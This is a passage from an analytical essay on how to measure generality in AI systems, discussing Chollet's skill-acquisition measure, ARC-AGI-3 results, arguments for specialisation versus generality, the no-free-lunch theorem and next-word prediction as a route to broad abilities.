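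AlphaFold's generality on this metric depends on which problems are plotted. If they are all proteins, and difficulty is measured by the scarcity of related sequences, its generality would be high. Its accuracy drops sharply only when such sequences are few, so its curve would be fairly close to a step. If the plot covered all cognitive tasks, AlphaFold would solve a small group of very hard problems and fail at trivial ones, so its generality would be low. Its capability would also be low, because protein structures would make up only a small share of the problems at any difficulty.

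In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which means high generality and low capability. Capability has since risen enormously, but the change in generality is less clear, because a model that does olympiad mathematics but can't recall an address from earlier in the day has an uneven curve of performance against difficulty. Measuring generality properly would need a difficulty scale that covers algebra, memory and everything else, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say only that such a scale may be possible.

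Their experiments also tested skills the subjects already had. The same curves could describe learning if each problem were a new skill to acquire, but its difficulty would then depend on how much teaching the learner received and what it already knew. They call this a research programme for years to come.

### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" from the testing of language models. They argue that intelligence tests for AI rest on three assumptions: that a system should do many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind the scores. They keep only the first, and define generality as a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from those it might face. If scores on different tasks correlate, they argue, overlap between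 the tasks may explain the correlation without any hidden quality called intelligence.

They support this with the theory of multitask learning, in which a system trains on several tasks at once and picks up structure that the tasks share. They claim that testing on *n* independently chosen tasks instead of one shrinks the error in estimating a model's general performance by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred tasks would cut the error to a tenth. An earlier line of their proof gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to accept, in which one error term shrinks with more examples per task and another shrinks only with more tasks. More examples of the same task can't make up for a lack of variety, so AlphaFold's results on thousands of protein chains give a precise estimate of one skill and almost no information about any other.

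Dhar and colleagues add that an average is not enough, because a model that fails the easy tasks and a model that fails the hard ones can have the same average. To distinguish them, they use the curve of success against difficulty and again define generality as the reciprocal of the curve's spread. They present their formula for the spread as following from the 2021 one, but theirs is different. It measures how widely the successes scatter around their own average difficulty. In the table above, the agent that solves everything up to 10 and the agent that solves everything from 10 to 20 have equally compact blocks of successes, so the new formula gives them the same generality, even though one fails the hard tasks and the other fails the easy ones. This flaw doesn't weaken the case for testing on many tasks, but the 2021 formula is the better measure of evenness.

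They also object to puzzle tests on practical grounds. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that scored higher on the puzzles were not reliably the ones people preferred. This is a reasonable argument against choosing a chatbot by its puzzle score, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or polish, which a model can produce without learning well.

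### Charging for knowledge and practice

By Dhar and colleagues' definition, two models that do equally well are equally general, however they got there. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, thinks that how they got there is what matters. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats skill as a product of intelligence and not as intelligence itself. If developers know the task in advance, they can buy as much skill as they like, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into skill at new tasks. (A group around the AI researcher Yann LeCun also judges systems by how fast they adapt.)

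In outline, each task contributes this much to the score:

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution present in the system before training. Experience is the relevant information the system takes in during training that is new to it. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution found in neither the starting system nor the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Chollet averages the result over the possible courses of training and over all the tasks in a chosen range.

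He illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the next example is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", the rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. A task has high generalisation difficulty when the simplest rule that fits the past examples works poorly on new ones.

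Suppose two systems reach full skill at the same task, so a test of skill alone would rate them equally. The task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and a value of 1, and both systems began with priors of 0.1. One needed 0.2 of experience and the other needed 0.5. When priors and experience are counted, the faster learner scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the slower one scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.

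AlphaFold's built-in geometry and the measured structures it trained on both add to the formula's denominator, which lowers its score. Generalising to proteins without close relatives in the training set raises the score somewhat, but that generalisation is within a single task.

Chollet's measure also discounts a model that has read the internet, but mainly for material relevant to the task. Reading a million recipes has little effect on a language model's score for algebra, but reading a million worked algebra solutions lowers it. The solutions add to the measure's denominator and reduce the generalisation difficulty of any exam question that resembles them. A high mark in a standard exam is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, while a high mark on a problem unlike anything in the training data is strong evidence.

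Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks. No method of solving problems beats any other when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so any good learner must be suited to some problems at the expense of the rest. This applies to people too, who are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and nearly helpless in four. People are also good at finding a short route through all the towns on a map, but a very simple program beats them at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that a single absolute scale of intelligence makes no sense, and that researchers should compare AI with people on tasks that people can learn. The measure then depends on human tasks again, but the tasks can be new, and the score reflects how a system learns them.

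Not everybody accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that it covers everything we mean by intelligence, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet himself says that other definitions may be valid and that he wants a useful one. His formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly, and researchers need a test that approximates it.

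### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ARC tests are an approximate way to measure how a system learns. To control for prior knowledge, they require only four kinds of knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after: that objects persist, that some objects pursue goals, how small numbers work, and basic geometry. They avoid language and anything people learn at school.

ARC-AGI-3, which the organisation ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of abstract turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, then plan and carry out a series of moves. About 500 members of the public tried the games. People can solve every game, though not every participant finished every level.

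The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes, since the number of actions measures how much experience the player used. ARC Prize first compared AI systems with the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was a problem because, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the minimum number of actions impossible to reach, however well the player did afterwards. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level.

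When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize had already explained the new, easier baseline when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, so the change in baseline can't account for the jump.

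The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It gives the model all the information it needs, but the model must select which notes to carry forward. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing long tasks. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. Across all reasoning levels, Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness.

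ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between developers and expects a future AGI to succeed with it. That is reasonable if deciding what to remember is part of the skill. But no human player had to forget their reasoning after each move and rely on notes, so the Provider Adapter result seems to be a fairer comparison with people, provided we accept that it describes the model and its memory software together.

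In the Provider Adapter run at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after those systems could finish the games. Astra's note-taking may partly explain the result. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact code of its own and wrote out its plans as sequences of operations.

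Astra did not use energy or money as sparingly. The two best runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a participant's brain used about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session. The gap is very large, although a commercial price and an electricity bill are not comparable. Chollet's 2019 paper lists computing and energy as possible additions to his definition, but the action count does not include them.

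ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other systems from July 2026 that scored between 85% and 100% on the public demonstration games. One of them writes a Python program that simulates the game, checks it, and plans its moves inside the simulation. Developers can study the public games while they build their software, so these scores also need to be treated with care. Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

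ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets this definition, and it had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the test is narrow. The games have a fixed format, a definite goal, and respond the same way every time, whereas much of what people learn has none of these features. A person learning to run a shop gets delayed and contradictory feedback, and has to decide what success means. Earlier models' failure at ARC-AGI-3 was good evidence that they lacked something people have. Success removes that evidence, but the test covers only a small part of "any skill a human can".

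### Does the reading count?

Joscha Bach objects to language models because he thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person. This objection is about Astra's training, before it made its first move. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes within a game, but not the text, code and reinforcement learning used to train it.

Chollet's formula does count this against a system, as priors, but only the part that helps with the task. The penalty is small if the games are as unfamiliar as ARC Prize intends, because Astra's reading then contained little of the solution, but it could be large if its training included many similar games. Outsiders can't tell which applies without knowing what OpenAI trained it on. Chollet also wrote in 2019 that a system with more built-in knowledge than such a test assumes should not take it, and a large language model plainly knows about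 more than objects, goals, small numbers and geometry. The human players had prior knowledge too, since most adults have played some sort of game.

The amount of training data is therefore a stronger objection to some achievements than to others. If a model solves a problem only after seeing thousands of near-copies, memory is a likely explanation. That explanation is weaker when the rules are new and the model works them out in fewer steps than a person. One could then regard the earlier reading as preparation that the developer provides once, much as evolution prepared the human brain. Bach's objection is still strong for skills that little has been written about and that take a lot of resources to practise, because the developer can't prepare the model for those in advance.

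### The trained model and the recipe behind it

Measuring generality by how a system learns requires deciding what counts as the learner. Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system", which produces solutions, from a "skill program", the solution it produces. When a neural network is trained to play a game, Chollet counts the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as the skill program. He therefore attributes no intelligence to the finished network, however skilled it is.

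The trained version of AlphaFold 2 that biologists use is a skill program. It can predict the structure of a protein it has never seen, but it learns nothing from doing so. On a strict reading, its skill-acquisition efficiency is zero, however accurate its predictions are.

AlphaFold's recipe, meaning its network design and training procedure, does learn, and the OpenFold experiment suggests that it needs fairly little data. It might do respectably if judged on protein structures alone, even with its built-in geometry counted as priors. But for it to learn anything else, people would have to redesign the inputs, the outputs and the measure of error, so they would be doing much of the adapting. Legg and Hutter made much the same point about Deep Blue. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would need its engineers to modify it.

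A chatbot's weights are also fixed after training, but it can still learn a new task during a conversation or a game from instructions, examples or feedback (in-context learning). When Astra works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and writes itself a strategy, the strategy is the skill program, and the trained model does the job that Chollet assigns to the intelligent system. Both training recipes can learn, so the clearest difference between the two kinds of model on this criterion is that only the chatbot goes on learning after training.

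A chatbot usually doesn't retain what it learns, so it starts the next game from nothing unless software saves its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for this gap in long-term memory. Chollet's formula doesn't penalise it, because for simplicity he assumes that every system starts each new task with only its original priors. He says the definition could be extended to a lifetime of learning. A person who learns one card game picks up the next one faster, so under the extended definition a chatbot that forgot each game would do worse relative to that person with every new one. It would still rank above AlphaFold, which couldn't learn any of the games.

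## Is generality the right aim, or does specialisation win?

A chatbot can learn a new game and AlphaFold can't, but some researchers think generality is the wrong aim. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the field should stop aiming for AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, co-wrote the paper. The paper's argument has four steps.

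1. Human intelligence is specialised, so an AI that matched it would not be general.
2. The existing definitions of AGI are infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to measure.
3. Specialists outperform generalists when resources are limited.
4. Researchers should therefore aim for systems that adapt quickly to useful tasks.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival. Walking feels easy and chess feels hard, yet chess has proved much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Some animals find their way by echoes, which people can't do well. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun told a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion"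 because we can only think of the problems we can grasp.

The chess example is about depth of skill more than breadth. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human skill at chess has a low limit, but a person can still learn chess, plumbing and medicine to a useful standard.

LeCun gives a better example in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random order, all the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people. The visual part of the brain mostly connects points that are close together, and neighbouring points in the scene would now arrive far apart. Nobody has done this experiment, but the reasoning is plausible. An artificial network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer would lose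 nothing from the reordering, because its design doesn't rely on neighbouring inputs being related. However, it would need more examples to learn to see in the first place. The brain's local connections make it less general but quicker to learn.

### What is wrong with the definitions?

Goldfeder and colleagues think a definition of AGI should describe something feasible, be consistent with the word "general", and let researchers measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because it covers every environment a computer could produce. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because its standard is a well-educated adult, who they say isn't general. They list OpenAI's definition twice in their table of failures, once under Morris and colleagues, and reject it for a different reason each time.

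The charge of inconsistency is mostly about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that terminology matters when it names a field's goal, and that anyone who thinks people are general may settle for imitating them. The warning is fair, but it doesn't change how many human tasks AlphaFold or a chatbot can do.

Infeasibility would be a more serious problem. They criticise Morris and colleagues for this too, although "a wide range of tasks" is much less than every possible task. Their argument is partly mathematical.

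### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's point that no method beats the others across all possible problems rests on the no-free-lunch theorem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so 2⁸ = 256 rules could connect the features to the taste.

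Suppose a learner tries six of the eight kinds and likes none of them. Four of the 256 rules fit these results, one for each possible pair of results for the last two kinds. The table compares a learner that expects the pattern to continue with a contrarian that expects the opposite.

| Truth about the two untried kinds | Accuracy of "neither is tasty" | Accuracy of "both are tasty" |
|---|---|---|
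| Neither is tasty | 100% | 0% |
| Only the first is tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Only the second is tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Both are tasty | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The other two possible predictions also average 50%. This holds whatever the first six bowls taste like, so every learning method averages 50% accuracy on inputs it hasn't seen.

This average gives all four rules equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the first six bowls are no evidence about the last two. Nobody can learn anything under that assumption, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept it. They keep the weaker conclusion that for any method that relies on data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such learner therefore needs assumptions, and no set of assumptions suits every possible world.

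Weighting all problems equally can also exaggerate how much the awkward cases matter in practice. Scientists usually choose between learning methods by testing them on data they held back from training. In theory, a rival way of choosing would win on just as many problems, weighted by performance, but *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems* (2020) concedes that problems where the rival wins are difficult to produce.

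The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. A program written by oatmeal experts would also average one half over all 256 rules. A specialist wins only when its assumptions fit its task better than a generalist's do, and a generalist can do well on many tasks if the tasks have enough in common.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that real problems have a lot in common. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Nearly all possible data are close to random by this measure. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real data sets compress far more than that, so they belong to a very small minority in which learning is possible.

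Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a learner designed for one field could work in others. They converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with columns as pixels, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The images looked nothing like photographs, but the networks still found patterns that held for new data. In another experiment, GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even language models with random weights did so. They conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem.

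This is good evidence against the claim that every field needs its own type of learner. It is weaker evidence that a single trained system could do everything, because the image networks learned each table separately. It also does not show that an image network is the best tool for predicting airline delays.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality is infeasible because, if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. But this assumes that every task needs its own share. One short program can add any two whole numbers, even though there are infinitely many such sums. The tasks people do are also a much smaller and more closely related set than all possible tasks.

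### Counting everything a brain might learn

In the same interview, LeCun argues that people are "ridiculously specialized" because the brain can compute only a tiny share of all possible functions. As an example, he treats each of the million fibres from one eye as either on or off, and asks how many ways there are to sort the resulting patterns into "yes" and "no".

With *n* inputs there are 2^*n* patterns. A yes/no function gives one of two answers to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^*n*) such functions. In the oatmeal example, *n* = 3.

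| Inputs | Patterns | Yes/no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000, a number with 301,030 digits | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

LeCun puts the number of functions at "two to the one million", but that is the number of patterns. The number of functions is 2 raised to that number, so he understates his own case.

A machine with *B* bits of memory has 2^*B* settings, so it can store at most 2^*B* different functions. To have a setting for every function of a million inputs, it would need 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. LeCun is therefore right that the brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions. But the same is true of AlphaFold, a chatbot, and any other AI anyone will ever build, so we can't use the count to choose between them.

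The count also gives every function equal weight, much as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Nearly all of these functions are random lists of answers with no pattern to learn, so we lose nothing by missing them. LeCun suggests that some of what looks random to us may have structure that our brains are not built to perceive. For example, physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and treat the rest of the molecules' motion as heat. There may well be useful patterns that people can't see, but the count doesn't show how many.

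### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis publicly replied to LeCun's podcast remarks in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepts the practical lesson of no free lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he thinks a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this respect he compares the brain and AI foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

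Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. In their view, people can do neither. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine, but say that even if it is, limits on memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny share of possible problems. They think we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

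Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines sets a low standard for generality. An ordinary laptop would meet it, since it could run any program if it had enough memory, but a laptop can't work out which program a new problem needs. Goldfeder and colleagues set a standard so high that nothing could meet it. People don't usually use "general" so strictly. For example, they call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat animals.

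The point about inventing chess seems stronger. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says people can't have general intelligence, because a $30 gadget can beat them at chess. But people designed the gadget, and in doing so found a way around their own limited memory. That is impressive adaptation, even if it took many people and several decades.

AlphaFold 2 isn't general in Hassabis's sense, since more time and data wouldn't let it take on a different kind of problem.

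### When learning several tasks helps or hurts

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a practical case for specialists. They point to animals that evolve to suit one habitat and companies that fail when a better-adapted rival appears. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at each than a specialist, and conclude that different AIs should do the two jobs.

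One reason they give is negative transfer. Suppose a network has only one adjustable number, *w*, and the best value of *w* is 1 for one task and −1 for another. If the error is the squared distance from the best value, training on both tasks equally gives *w* = 0, with an error of 1 on each. Two separate networks would have no error, and neither would a single network with a second adjustable number and some way to distinguish the tasks.

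Shared training can also help. If both tasks need the same value of *w* but each has only a few equally noisy examples, training on them together doubles the data and halves the expected squared error. Whether a protein model would gain or lose from learning about laundry depends on how much the two tasks share and how much capacity the network has.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2017 review for negative transfer, in which learning one task worsens performance on another, but give no measurements of it. InstructGPT's lower scores in reading comprehension and translation are a measured example.

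Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) state the trade-off more formally in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*. Of two models of the same size, the one that concentrates on a few subjects does better at them, and its lead grows as the other has to cover more subjects. Their argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that the subjects are sufficiently independent, which is the point in dispute.

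One model, built to show that narrow models can work, has 37.5 million parameters and only analyses how beams bend. All its answers had the right structure. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 1.08, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. These are good results for a tiny model, but neither figure compares it with a general model of the same size.

There is also a theorem in favour of shared learning. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, prefer specialised systems but discuss this theorem, known as Stein's paradox, as an argument against them. Suppose you measure five unrelated quantities once each, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. You can do better on average by multiplying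 all five measurements by

1 − (5 − 2) ÷ (the sum of their squares).

If the squares add up to 15, the factor is 0.8, so you shrink every estimate by a fifth. Whatever the true values are, this gives a lower expected total error than estimating each quantity separately. The method works for any three or more quantities.

But the guarantee covers only the total error, and the estimate of any single quantity may get worse. A biologist who cares only about proteins therefore has no assurance that learning about laundry would help. The gain is also small if the true values are very large compared with the noise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the theorem does not account for the computation required, and that pooling data raises privacy problems and lets malicious users poison a larger system.

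Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could match AlphaFold if it specialised internally, for example by sending different requests to different parts of its network. This makes their prediction hard to refute, because they could say that any successful general system had specialised internally. They also concede much of what a supporter of general systems wants, since the user would still have one AI that could both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

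They also accept that domain knowledge becomes less useful as computing power grows. Developers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but they expect that model to benefit from working only on proteins. They may be right, but larger networks may reduce that benefit too if negative transfer comes partly from limited capacity, as in the example with a single *w*.

### Many uses or many abilities?

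It isn't always obvious which systems count as specialised. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider several ways to measure generality, including by the number of uses a system has. But the same use can be described in different ways. If a social media company uses a language model to translate messages, the use could be "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token". If broad areas such as social media count as uses, an encryption routine may be more general-purpose than a chatbot, although it only scrambles and unscrambles data.

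They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do, however complicated the system is inside. By this measure, a model with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers the public only one service, just as a company that sells only one thing is specialised even though it handles its own accounts, sales and staffing.

AlphaFold 2 has many uses in biology, from studying diseases to designing drugs, but it does only one task. It therefore looks much more general if we count uses instead of tasks. A chatbot is more general than AlphaFold 2 only if we count different requests as different tasks, as we surely should.

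The best laundry-folding robot might need broad training even though it offers only one service, because it may have to recognise an inside-out sock, handle cloth that changes shape in its grip, and notice a cat asleep on the pile. Goldfeder and colleagues could be right that people should use separate products for proteins and laundry, even if both work best when built from the same general model.

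El-Mhamdi and colleagues are mainly interested in which systems are safer and easier to check. Their answer could be right whichever kind of system is closer to AGI.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An AI has SAI if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to his view that people should be the benchmark.

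SAI is an ambitious alternative to AGI. A system doesn't need every skill at once, which saves resources, but it must be able to learn any human task and then outperform people at it. Many people would call such a system general. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, so he disagrees with supporters of AGI partly about the name and partly about how to build such machines.

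Goldfeder and colleagues also say that speed of learning is easier to measure than an endless list of skills. But researchers would still have to choose which tasks to test, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not say what makes a task useful. Speed alone can also mislead, because a system that has already practised something similar will seem to learn almost instantly. Chollet's measure tries to correct for this by giving a system a lower score the more it relied on prior knowledge and experience.

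AlphaFold 2 would do very badly by their measure, but this is no contradiction, because they use it to show how well a specialist can perform and do not claim that it is close to AGI or SAI. LeCun told Manyika that today's protein models are "really specialized" and that researchers hope for more generic ones. He suggests training a generic model on plenty of data from different sources, then adapting it to experiments where data are scarce. That is an argument for sharing what a model learns across tasks, at least at first.

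Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to learn mainly by self-supervision, predicting one part of the data from another without human labels. Language models already start their training this way. Goldfeder and colleagues also favour world models, which predict the results of a system's actions. A robot with a good world model could try out several actions in simulation before it moved. LeCun wants these models to ignore unpredictable details, much as the gas laws ignore individual molecules. The proposal for SAI doesn't require any one design.

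They doubt that language models are the right basis because small errors build up as a model writes one token after another. If the chance of an error at each step is *e*, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. But this assumes that errors are independent, and an error ruins the answer only if the model can't correct it. A model can recover by running its code, reading the error message and trying again. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, seven months after the SAI proposal, also suggest that language models can now handle long series of actions, at least in games that respond the same way every time.

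The ARC-AGI-3 entry that plans its moves inside its own simulation of the game already uses a simple world model. The kind LeCun has in mind would be harder to build, because the physical world is noisy and no short program describes it. A system would have to learn for itself which details to leave out.

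## Why might learning language give broad abilities?

Language models first learn to predict the next word. In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this task is far broader than it sounds, because people write about nearly everything and predicting their words well requires knowledge of all those subjects.

In 2015 a team at Google began work on a phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word. Some words are easy to predict. A program that only counts which words tend to follow which will correctly suggest "Dumpty" after "Humpty". Predicting others takes much more than these counts.

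- To give the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies, a model has to know the height of the mountain and the thickness of a penny, then divide. The answer is nearly four million.
- A shipping container holds 436 twelve-packs or 240 24-packs, and the sentence goes on to recommend one of them. The twelve-packs come to 5,232 items and the 24-packs to 5,760, so the 24-packs are the better choice.
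- Jen has stayed indoors for days since her dog died, and her friends decide to do something. The model has to work out what the friends think Jen feels and needs.

Agüera y Arcas points out that any test people can write down, from a law exam to a moral dilemma, can be posed as a fill-in-the-blank question. Next-word prediction therefore includes every task people do at a keyboard. In September 2026 he told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system much broader abilities.

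For years, AI researchers took the same observation to mean that their predictors would always be mediocre, because good prediction would require AGI. Agüera y Arcas agreed until 2021, when he had interesting conversations with LaMDA, a very large next-word predictor at Google that also passed many aptitude tests.

But his argument shows only what perfect prediction would require, which may be much more than a model learns from imperfect prediction. For example, a perfect predictor would need AlphaFold's skill to complete a sentence that ends with the coordinates of an atom in a newly discovered protein. But very little text contains such sentences, and a model can reduce its loss in many easier ways.

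Few tokens require real reasoning to predict, and training minimises the average loss over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is like this, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 20% probability to being certain of it. The loss on each of those tokens falls by log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, but the average loss falls by only 0.0023 bits per token. Learning to reason therefore improves the average only slightly, which may be why reasoning abilities appeared only in very large models trained on a great deal of text.

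### What would make the claim false?

The AGI-complete claim can easily become impossible to refute, since its supporters could blame any failure on incomplete mastery of language. To test it, researchers would have to choose a measure of mastery in advance, such as the loss on newly written text. It would count against the claim if that loss kept falling while models got no better at unfamiliar tasks, or if a model predicted new text better than people do but still couldn't do much of the work people do at a keyboard.

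A keyboard ability that doesn't help with prediction would also refute the claim. Long-term memory may be one. In training, a model predicts each word from the earlier words in the same passage, so remembering last week's conversation would not improve its predictions. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

It is less clear that learning to predict text makes a model accurate. Where people usually get something wrong, the best prediction is their mistake. A good predictor may still need to learn the right answer to continue an expert's text differently from a beginner's. But developers then have to train the model further to give the expert's answer when a user asks.

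### Training for each task, or training broadly

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two routes to capable AI. On the task-based route, developers optimise a system for each task. On the generalisation-based route, a system learns from broad experience and can then understand new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo compares the task-based route to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, but engineers have to design a separate way to apply it to each job. His example of generalisation is GPT-2. OpenAI trained it to predict text, and it then set records on other language tasks without training for them.

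Ngo expects the task-based route to work well where data are plentiful, as with driving, but to struggle with jobs such as running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors and the government, and it seems virtually impossible to simulate all of that. Learning by trial and error can also take billions of steps, and there are far too few chief executives to provide that much data. A system on the generalisation-based route could learn how to plan and acquire new skills by training on other tasks with more data, much as people do in childhood, and then use those abilities to run the company.

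AlphaFold 2 belongs on the task-based route. It can handle proteins it has never seen, but they are new examples of the same task. Ngo treats the two routes as ends of a spectrum. He gives a similar example in AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself and then had to play people, who use different strategies. A language model that has only been trained to predict the next word is near the other end. Later training moves it somewhat toward the task-based end, because developers also train it directly on instructions, mathematics and code.

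Breadth alone doesn't show whether a system's learning carries over to new tasks or whether it was trained on each task it can do. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, could do about 600 things, including chatting, labelling images and operating a robot, but DeepMind had trained it on those tasks. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* notes that Gato was generally worse than models built for a single function. A chatbot could also be broad because its developers trained it on so many tasks that users rarely think of a new one. Evidence that learning carries over therefore has to come from tasks that the training didn't cover.

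### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is the most familiar evidence of this kind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called it especially meaningful for general AI because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training text to any task a user can describe. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", which they define as opposites with the same number of letters, such as love and hate. They do not count a system as general merely because it was trained on many tasks at once, since it still does only what its engineers had in mind.

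Next-word prediction rewards a model for picking up patterns from the text it has just read. For example, a model halfway down a list of English words and their Welsh translations predicts better if it has picked up that a Welsh translation follows each English word. Training on enough lists, tables and worked examples might therefore teach a model to pick up patterns in general, including ones that were not in its training text.

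It is hard to prove that a task is new to a model trained on much of the internet. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested language models on a task that probably was new to them. They gave the models the raw bytes of pictures and sound recordings and measured how well the models predicted each byte from the ones before it.

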